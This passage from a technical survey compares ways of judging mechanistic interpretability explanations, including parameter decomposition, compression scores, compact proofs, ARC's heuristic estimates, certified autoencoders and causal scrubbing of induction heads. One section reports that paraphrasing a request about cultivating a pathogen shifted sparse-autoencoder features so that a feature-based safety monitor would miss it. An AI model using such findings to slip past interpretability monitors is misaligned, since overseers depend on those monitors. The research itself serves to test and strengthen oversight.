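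*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) builds the components from rank-one pieces to reduce computation. Small trained networks estimate how important each piece is on each input. Training then shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks, including two on which the earlier method failed.

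*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one token position. Just naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits, at $\log_2$ 10,000 bits each, so the description is still long.

The method's main addition is an adversary that chooses which unimportant components to shrink, and by how much, to damage the output most. Without it, someone could invent a separate component for every input, each giving the right output on that input, and add one more to make the sum match the network's weights. Every input would then have a very short description that had nothing to do with how the network works. Switching on the supposedly unimportant components in different combinations would expose this by ruining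 the output. Counting the dictionary of components as part of the description would also expose it, because the dictionary would grow with the data, but the method doesn't count it.

The decomposition lost a fair amount of the model's performance. The last column shows how much of the original training would have been enough to reach the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
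|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces marked as important | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary did far more damage, producing a divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps. Some supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore have large effects in certain combinations. The result on feature splitting was more encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used most of any extra capacity.

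Someone still has to group the pieces into mechanisms. The bit count favours merging pieces that are often active together, and Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested whether joint activity is the right basis for grouping. Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity, which compares the pieces' effects on the output, would do better. On 20 decomposed toy networks, grouping by joint activity scored 0.99 for matching the known mechanisms, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Fisher similarity did no better than chance. Joint activity also gave the least damaging compression of the 67-million-parameter model. However, the toy result used the correct number of groups, which a researcher would not normally know. On 27 artificial decompositions designed as a separate test, joint activity was at chance and Fisher similarity scored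 0.36.

### The choice of language

The most serious problem for the principle is that description length depends on the language used. Suppose a new notation has a short name for the main routine in explanation B, so that stating B takes 600 bits instead of 5,000. On 1,000 inputs, B now takes 650 bits in total, fewer than A, although neither explanation makes any new claim about the network.

Which explanation is shortest can depend on the language used to write it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same data differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages. This constant becomes unimportant with enough data, but it can be larger than the difference between two rival explanations. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program. In practice, researchers use much more limited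 codes, and the choice of code can change the number of bits needed to describe every input, so more data doesn't remove the problem.

The value of $\alpha$ is one such choice, and counting rank separately in each layer is another. Braun and colleagues point out that a computation spread over several layers can then have a longer description than essentially the same computation in one layer. The later grouping method counts only pieces that are active at the same token position, so it may miss the connection between the two halves of an induction head, which can operate at different positions.

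*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining description length relative to a background theory. It also notes that simplicity, a traditional virtue in science, could instead mean the number of entities an explanation mentions or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank explanations differently.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so it makes sense to fix the language in advance, count the length of any new definitions, and score all the rival explanations in it. This prevents anyone from shortening a favoured explanation by inventing a convenient name for its mechanism after seeing the results. The absolute number of bits still means little, but differences between explanations become more informative. The shared language can still favour one kind of explanation, so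 researchers should also check whether the ranking stays the same in other reasonable languages.

Bushnaq and colleagues similarly used three measures of sparsity to compare their decomposition with transcoders: active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP, and total active parameters. Their method gave the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy on all three. The advantage disappeared when the methods were trained on matched objectives, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained on. Agreement between several measures is therefore reassuring only if the rest of the comparison is fair.

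### Short codes that people can't read

A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but nobody can read it. To address this problem, Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement they call independent additivity. People must be able to understand each feature separately, and understanding several together must amount to understanding each one. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs, so people could not learn how every feature changes the meaning of every other. The requirement is a good one, but it doesn't follow from the principle that the shortest description is best, and it may rule out the shortest code. It also doesn't supply the descriptions in words, which the bit count leaves out.

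Low rank doesn't guarantee readability either. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some rank-one pieces, the simplest possible by rank, seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. To encourage the method to separate the jobs, they added a penalty on pieces that are often active. Their theoretical argument for the penalty is that a frequently used piece must be stated more precisely because any error in it affects more inputs, but they chose the penalty's form largely by trial and error. They also concede that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a principled general measure of a piece's computational simplicity.

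### What doesn't compress

Some of what a network learns may be impossible to compress. If it has memorised 10,000 random ten-digit phone numbers, any complete description must include about 332,000 bits of digits. "The network looks up phone numbers" is a useful explanation of the method, but it doesn't predict any of the numbers. Defenders of the shortest-description principle can reply that a long description is the right result here, because its length counts the rule separately from the facts the rule leaves unexplained. But a poor compression score alone doesn't show whether the network has no simpler structure or the researcher has failed to find it.

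Rare behaviour is a bigger concern. Identifying one exceptional input among a million takes about 20 bits. If the mechanism behind the exception takes 500 bits to describe, the shortest description will list the exception and leave out the mechanism, even if that mechanism is what a safety researcher most needs to know. Bushnaq and colleagues accept a similar trade-off when they argue that dropping weak, mostly inactive circuitry is usually worthwhile because such circuitry matters only in very rare cases. Whether this is acceptable depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour would have to give rare cases extra weight or study them separately.

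### Scores and stories

A compression score charges for every part and every exception, whereas a narrative can add them for free. Naming one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes about 7.2 bits, so the full indirect-object circuit of 26 heads costs about 93 bits more than the 13-head version. On ordinary sentences the smaller circuit was also more faithful, so a score based on those sentences would prefer it and leave out the backup heads. A score would favour including them only if the record also covered damaged versions of the network. (A related approach measures compression by the length of a proof about a network's performance.)

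These scores also ignore labels. Calling a piece "German" or "French" doesn't change the number of bits, but it can matter a great deal to someone who wants to change the model. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model, results improved when the experimenter adjusted only the piece whose label mentioned only German. Bushnaq and colleagues used a label to find a piece that helps complete emoticons, then edited it by hand so that the model favoured "o" as the next character. The edit worked, but they had deliberately picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

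## Can the length of a proof measure how well a network is understood?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much computation an explanation saves, whereas a compression score measures how briefly someone can describe a network. Running a small network on every possible input gives its accuracy, but someone who knows how the network works should be able to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. On this proposal, a good explanation leads to a short proof of a tight bound on accuracy.

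We can use the earlier toy network, which returns $3a + 2b + 0.1c$ for whole numbers from 0 to 10, to compare proofs about how often the output exceeds 20. Running all 1,331 inputs gives the exact answer, 66.6%. If we know that $c$ hardly matters, we can set it to 0, which makes the output as small as possible, and check only the 121 combinations of $a$ and $b$. The output exceeds 20 for 77 of them, which proves that the true figure is at least 63.6%. Setting $b$ to 0 as well leaves 11 cases but proves only that the figure is at least 36.4%. Each step makes the proof 11 times shorter, but the second loosens the bound much more because $b$ affects the output more than $c$ does.

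A false explanation can't produce a false bound. If we claimed that only $c$ matters and set $a$ and $b$ to 0, the output would never exceed 20, so we would prove only that the true figure is at least 0%, which is correct but useless. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, gives some false hypotheses perfect scores.

In general, the proof consists of a computation $C$ and a mathematical argument. The computation takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that for every network $M$ of the given design,

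$$C(M) \le \text{average score of } M.$$

Running $C$ on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum for that network. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of elementary arithmetic operations needed to run $C$. They describe the method as a worst-case ablation because it gives each unexplained part the most damaging value rather than a random one.

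Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this can test mechanistic explanations found by other methods. The test rewards accuracy and simplicity directly, and precision because precise explanations allow tighter bounds. An exact copy of the network gets no credit because it offers no quicker proof than running every input.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers trained to return the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough to run them all. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and gives its answer at the last position.

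They first studied one network with the usual informal methods, then checked their account on the other 150. The head attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number is in the last position. A 50 therefore gets about 53% of the attention when the other three numbers are 49s, and about 93% when they are 47s. The head then copies whatever it attends to by raising that number's logit. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

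Each of these facts can shorten the proof. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so if the network is right on 50, 20, 20, 40 and on 50, 10, 10, 40, it must also be right on 50, 20, 10, 40. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Because order hardly matters, the proof can also assume the least favourable order instead of checking each one. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. The bound is looser because the proof counts an input as a failure if the network is wrong on any of the simpler inputs that stand in for it.

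An even shorter proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can group together all the numbers well below the largest one, because the head pays little attention to any of them, and assume that the head copies whichever would do the most harm. It can also calculate the greatest harm the direct path could do just once, instead of for every pair of numbers.

Treating parts separately like this can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 to the right answer when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$, while another contributes 0 when $y = 1$ and 10 when $y = 2$, in each case give or take 1. Together they always contribute at least 9. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets only $0 + (-1) = -1$, because the two worst cases occur at different values of $y$. Moving the second part's average for each $y$ into the first part fixes this,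 since the first part then always contributes 10. The proof only has to treat the variation of 1 separately, so it recovers the bound of 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick".

They tried 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are variants of the sub-cubic one. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the number of operations rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
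|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified to one main direction | $2^{22}$ (4 million) | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remaining error | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is impressive because it needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, yet the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The later steps gain less. Simplifying the attention calculation reduces the work for that part in principle, but it doesn't shorten the whole proof for networks this small. Gross and colleagues also found no efficient way to verify the copying, so every version still multiplies out the full matrices for that part.

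### Does a shorter proof mean better understanding?

To compare proof length with understanding, Gross and colleagues separately measured how much each proof leaves unexplained. They counted the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that leave less unexplained tend to be shorter. This is partly to be expected, since a researcher who assumes more structure has fewer cases to check.

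Differences between networks provide more independent evidence. Some of the proofs treat the attention calculation as if it had only one important direction, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. Using proofs of the same type and length, Gross and colleagues generally proved tighter bounds for the networks that fit this simplification better. In the clearest case, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Later work on networks that learned group operations also found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same proof length.

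However, a bound can also be poor because the mathematics behind it is poor. The mean+diff trick raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without making the proof noticeably longer. The trick arguably uses some understanding of the network, since it depends on knowing which parts barely vary, but a researcher could know this and still not think of the trick. The measure thus partly reflects how good the researcher is at writing proofs.

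This measure also doesn't give a single ranking of explanations. If one explanation supports a shorter proof and another a tighter bound, someone has to decide how much looser a bound to accept for a shorter proof. The comparison is much clearer when two proofs have the same length or the same bound. Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks, so in this case the method checked an explanation but did not improve it.

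### Small errors that add up

A proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, even if that combination never occurs. Suppose a network has 10,000 small irregularities, each pushing the output up or down by 0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it establishes that they can't all push in the same direction.

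Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together, and one main direction describes the product well. They tried to save work by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. The direct path, which hardly affects the answers, caused similar trouble. A sub-cubic proof guaranteed 63.3% accuracy with a careful bound on the error from simplifying that path, but only 0.0003% with a cruder bound.

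They call such errors structureless because nobody can find a pattern that explains why the errors cancel, and they suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If they are right, a long proof doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher has misunderstood the mechanism. The researcher might understand everything that matters and still lack a short proof that thousands of negligible errors don't add up to a large one.

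### A proof for an MLP

MLPs are harder to compress than attention heads because they apply a nonlinear function to many mixed signals. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles and that, in this type, the MLP doubles an angle, but they had established the doubling only by running the MLP on every input.

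Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP does it. The network uses a few frequencies $k$, and most neurons respond mainly to one of them. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, an offset to the angle, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' outputs therefore approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

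Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

This account lets us bound the MLP's error without running all the inputs. A bound on the curve's steepness, together with the positions and widths of the rectangles, limits how far their total area can be from the true integral. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. For the four frequencies in the main network, Yip and colleagues proved that the error was at most 48–70% of the integral's average size. They count any bound below 100% as meaningful, but these bounds are more than ten times the actual error, which was 3–5%.

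The gap exists because errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse next to it, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for this. They also trained 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151, the frequencies matched in every neuron. Within those 100, the actual error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, and the median bound for these was 40%, compared with 85% from a naive calculation.

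The bound covers only one part of the MLP's calculation, and it didn't reveal that the account was incomplete. Yip and colleagues found this by comparing formulas for two mechanisms with the network's logits. The formula for the angle-doubling mechanism explained 86% of the variation in the logits, while the formula for a rival mechanism explained 98%. They traced the discrepancy to a weaker signal at twice each neuron's main frequency, which helps when the main mechanism barely distinguishes the right answer from the others.

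### Proofs for language models

Researchers wrote each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the work. A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, describes many layers of a network with a single set of features. With a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof, researchers could apply it to any network for which they could train a crosscoder.

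The recipe works through the network layer by layer. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be a bound on the difference between the real activations at layer $\ell$ and the crosscoder's version of them. Then

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + t_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_\ell$ is a bound on the new error at that layer. If every layer could triple a difference and added a new error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers would be about 2,950, however small the actual error was.

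The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful bound for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model, and they don't expect the current procedure to produce one. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron, so the proof can't treat them separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for 30% of the features' total input to a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

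The researchers then removed all but the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. A crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63% of the performance of an ordinary crosscoder's full reconstruction, while one trained without it kept 10%. The penalty's trade-offs were similar in other models, whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. The attempt to write a proof therefore produced a useful way to train crosscoders, although researchers still can't write the proof.

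### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest getting around structureless errors by giving up the guarantee and asking what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has pursued this idea under the name of heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument presumes that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

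Suppose each of two neurons is active on 10% of inputs. A proof that uses only this fact can conclude that both are active together on somewhere between 0% and 10% of inputs. A heuristic argument estimates 1%, from

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \text{Cov}(X, Y),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are 1 when the respective neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and the covariance is presumed to be zero. If someone then inspects the weights and finds that both neurons respond to the same signal, the covariance becomes 0.09 and the estimate rises to 10%. In the same way, a heuristic argument would put the total of the 10,000 small errors at around 1 unless someone showed that they had a common cause.

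The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its estimates mechanistic and contrasts them with sampling. Sampling relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones, and ARC never wants to rely on this assumption. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal overview of the programme, illustrates the difference with a problem from number theory, which is to determine whether numbers up to $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each even case scores +1 and each odd case scores −1, and the task is to estimate the average.

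If we check 1,000 numbers and find 530 even cases and 470 odd ones, the difference is 60, so sampling gives an estimate of $60/1{,}000 = 0.06$. The mechanistic estimate presumes that the two cases are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. Each check therefore gives information only about the number we checked, and the estimate is $60/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000006. If the presumption is wrong, this estimate could be much worse than sampling. ARC is betting that every such failure has a structural reason, and that adding this reason to the argument will correct the estimate.

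In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposed a conjecture that has since become central to the programme. Its average-case form states that for any network design and any level of precision, some mechanistic method estimates at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that design. The post does not require the explanation to be understandable to humans. It may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's behaviour. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, in contrast, started from features that people can label.

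The best result so far concerns MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They use the known input distribution and the weights to work out, layer by layer, the activations' means, how they vary together, and more detailed statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. They leave out statistics beyond a chosen level of detail.

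For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, they proved that their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and equal computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. For eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

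The advantage is greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always find no cases. Safety researchers care about this because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing.

Trained networks remain an open problem. Training selects weights because they work together, so the presumption of independence is least reliable in the networks that people want to understand. ARC hopes to monitor training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and supply it to the estimator as advice. This could also help if a finished network's weights were so scrambled that nobody could recover the structure from them. But according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC didn't yet fully understand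 a single non-trivial example of finding and using structure in this way, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Even tiny networks are still hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he sees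 a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

### Certifying a replacement network

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the guarantee but apply it to a narrower question than how well a language model performs. They ask how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the part of the model it stands in for when someone rewords the input.

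Ladner and Althoff first tested whether the same features activate when a sentence is reworded. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that sense of "culture". After a slight paraphrase, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, so someone monitoring the features for dangerous requests would have let the paraphrase through. They then tested five model families by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having another model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after, using the same measure of overlap that other researchers use for circuits. The table gives some of the averages across layers.

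| Model and replacement | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means the two lists share about 11 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means about 5. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, so they are not typical.

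A change in features isn't always the replacement's fault. The underlying model changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the paraphrases with a single synonym, and an accurate replacement should reflect changes in what the model computes. But this probably doesn't explain everything. GPT-2's transcoder kept far more of its features than its autoencoder did, although both were attached to the same model. (They do represent different parts of it, which could account for some of the difference.)

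Stable features aren't enough either, since a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would be stable but misleading. Ladner and Althoff therefore measure how closely the replacement matches the model. At each layer, they take the model's activations on reworded versions of a sentence and construct a continuous region that contains them all. A verification program then tries to prove that, everywhere in this region, no coordinate of the replacement's output differs from the model's by more than $\delta$. They try different values of $\delta$ to find the smallest one the program can prove. A separate search looks for points in the region where the difference is large. The true maximum lies between the largest difference found and the smallest proven $\delta$.

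In GPT-2, both figures rose in the later layers, so the replacements do become less accurate there and the high bounds aren't just a result of cautious proofs. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the worst-case difference. This reduced the certified error bound by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to about 14. Having fewer active features makes the description shorter, but the description may leave out something important.

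Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 under rewording for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features. The real number may be higher, because the proof gives only a minimum. They attribute the low figure mainly to the model's own sensitivity to wording. This is plausible given how often its predictions changed, but they didn't measure how much of it is due to the proof being conservative.

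The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one block falls within the region checked for the next. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the checked region was about five times too small. Carrying the original set of inputs through the attention layers and MLPs would avoid checking separate regions, but the bounds often become too loose to be useful, much as they did in the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

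## What happens when both approaches judge the same finding?

Researchers rarely apply a formal criterion to a well-known narrative explanation. When they have, the result has often conflicted with the narrative, though the conflict has not always counted against the explanation.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a passage mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs Durs", the head raises the probability of "ley", which followed "Durs" the first time. In the standard account, this takes two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head in the later layer attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

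Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. During training, the drop grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't pair two heads to form an induction head, showed neither change.

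Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each position could carry information about the previous token without using another layer. One-layer models now learned from context, and deeper ones did so earlier in training. They also knocked out induction heads in small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from these heads.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large models. It reports no experiments that knock out heads in the largest models. Those models might have learned to combine layers at the point in training when induction heads formed, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

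Later work supports parts of the case. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task, while zeroing other heads at random had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of the task and found a simple structure in the weights that implement the induction head. Only three dimensions of the parameter space accounted for the head's emergence.

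### The causal scrubbing test

Redwood tested the standard account on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two heads in the second layer had the expected attention pattern. The team used ordinary web text but kept only examples ending in a token after which repetition is particularly useful for predicting the next token. This selection should favour the account.

The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these examples. When the team replaced the two heads' outputs with their outputs on other text, the loss rose to 0.213. The heads therefore reduce the loss by 0.053, and the team scored each explanation by how much of that reduction remained after scrubbing.

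An attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at the current position and the key at each earlier position determines how much the head attends to that earlier position, and the value is what the head copies from it. According to the account, the query in the Dursley example should depend only on the current token, "urs", the key at "ley" only on the record that "urs" came before it, and the value only on "ley" itself. Redwood let the real text reach the heads by these routes and used another passage for all other inputs.

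| Explanation | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| Refinement 1: add the average behaviour of all first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Refinement 2: let the last three tokens matter for keys and queries | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Refinement 3: leave four first-layer heads intact | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Refinement 4: simplify those heads again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

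The standard account did worst on queries. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way before it reaches the induction heads. Refinement 1 includes this effect but still assumes that the text doesn't significantly affect the first-layer heads' attention. Refinement 2 allows for longer matches. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier passage, and a head might respond more strongly to two matching tokens than to one.

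Refinement 3 deals with three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, one of them attends to all the other occurrences of "Democratic". Their average attention pattern approximates this poorly because the copies are in different places in each text. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but the explanation then no longer makes any claim about how those four heads work.

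Refinement 4 recovers most of that detail. A first-layer head gets the same information from another copy of a token as from the token itself, so these three heads should behave almost as if they attended only to the current position. Redwood enforced this claim for the queries and went back to the simplified previous-token head for the keys. The score fell by five points, but the explanation now included specific claims about all four heads.

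The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". A further version allowed for a few such exceptions, which explained some of the remaining error and raised the total to 89%.

Redwood's hypotheses specified which information reaches the induction heads but not what the heads do with it, so even a perfect score would not have confirmed that the heads perform induction. The evidence that they do still comes from their attention patterns and their behaviour on repeated text.

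### What does 35% mean?

The 35% is a share of the 0.053 reduction in loss that the two heads provide, and it corresponds to a scrubbed loss of about 0.194. If Redwood Research had used a cruder model with a loss of 1 as the baseline, the same explanation would have scored 96%. Redwood used a crude baseline, shuffled answers, for the parenthesis checker, so the 72% there is not comparable with the 35% here. Redwood describes the percentage as an aid for comparing losses that is "not very meaningful as a fraction". The order of the refinements is more trustworthy, because a different baseline would change all the percentages but not their order.

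Shlegeris later called it a substantial mistake to think he knew how to interpret such scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. Redwood's scores were much lower, and he thought those explanations might be either good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms that give the same answer.

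Before announcing the result, Redwood asked some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently knew about how much of the heads' behavior the simple diagram left out. This makes the low score less damaging to their judgement, but it also shows a weakness of narratives, because a reader who had only the diagram could easily have thought it was nearly complete.

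The standard account seems to describe part of the mechanism correctly, but its claim that queries depend only on the current token's embedding is false, since enforcing it destroyed about half of the heads' contribution. The refinements mostly added routes by which information reaches the heads. They kept the previous-token head, the match and the copying, and qualified only the claim that the previous-token head always looks one token back.

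In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) argued about whether a head should be called an "induction head" if induction only partly describes what it does. One participant denied that induction heads exist, at least as heads "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". Olsson and colleagues had made a weaker claim, defining induction heads by how they behave on repeated random tokens, which leaves open what else they do on ordinary text. Nanda defended this weaker claim. He did not think the heads do only induction, but he found it significant that some heads clearly do it and others seem irrelevant.

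In the same dialogue, one side suggested that an explanation of a large model should recover about 99% of its performance. If the baseline is a model whose components have been replaced by their averages, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, then the leading model. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore recover a very high percentage without covering anything that GPT-2 couldn't do. By a rough estimate, an explanation that recovered less than 98% would perform only as well as GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5.

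Nanda thought this bar was too high. He expected models to consist of many untidy rules of thumb that interact in complicated ways, so nobody would reach 99%. He also suggested that much of the safety-relevant difference between the two GPT models lies in a few crucial places. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* also records his suggestion that some of the lost performance may come from "clumsiness in our ablations". For example, a head may exist partly to cancel another head's output, and scrubbing one upsets the balance. The reply was that the loss could just as well mean the explanation is wrong.

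Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation to see whether performance recovers. Retraining would restore any balance the substitution had upset, but the model might also relearn whatever the explanation had left out, so recovered performance would be hard to interpret.

As with the parenthesis checker, more specific explanations tend to score lower. The dialogue's best example of a well-explained component was a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. A general description of what the head does recovered 77% of its effect, but a more specific account of how it does it recovered only 30–40%. In the comments, John Wentworth called 99% a reasonable everyday standard, while Rohin Shah pointed out that explanations that leave out most of the network don't reach it, even for one piece of behaviour.

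No single threshold suits every purpose. Together with the other evidence, 35% is enough to show that a model contains an induction mechanism. But even 91% is too low to show that a head does nothing else, because the remaining 9% could include the behaviour someone wants to rule out.

### Three accounts of group operations

Both sides accepted roughly the same mechanism for induction heads. In the next case, two teams studied the same kind of network but described different algorithms.

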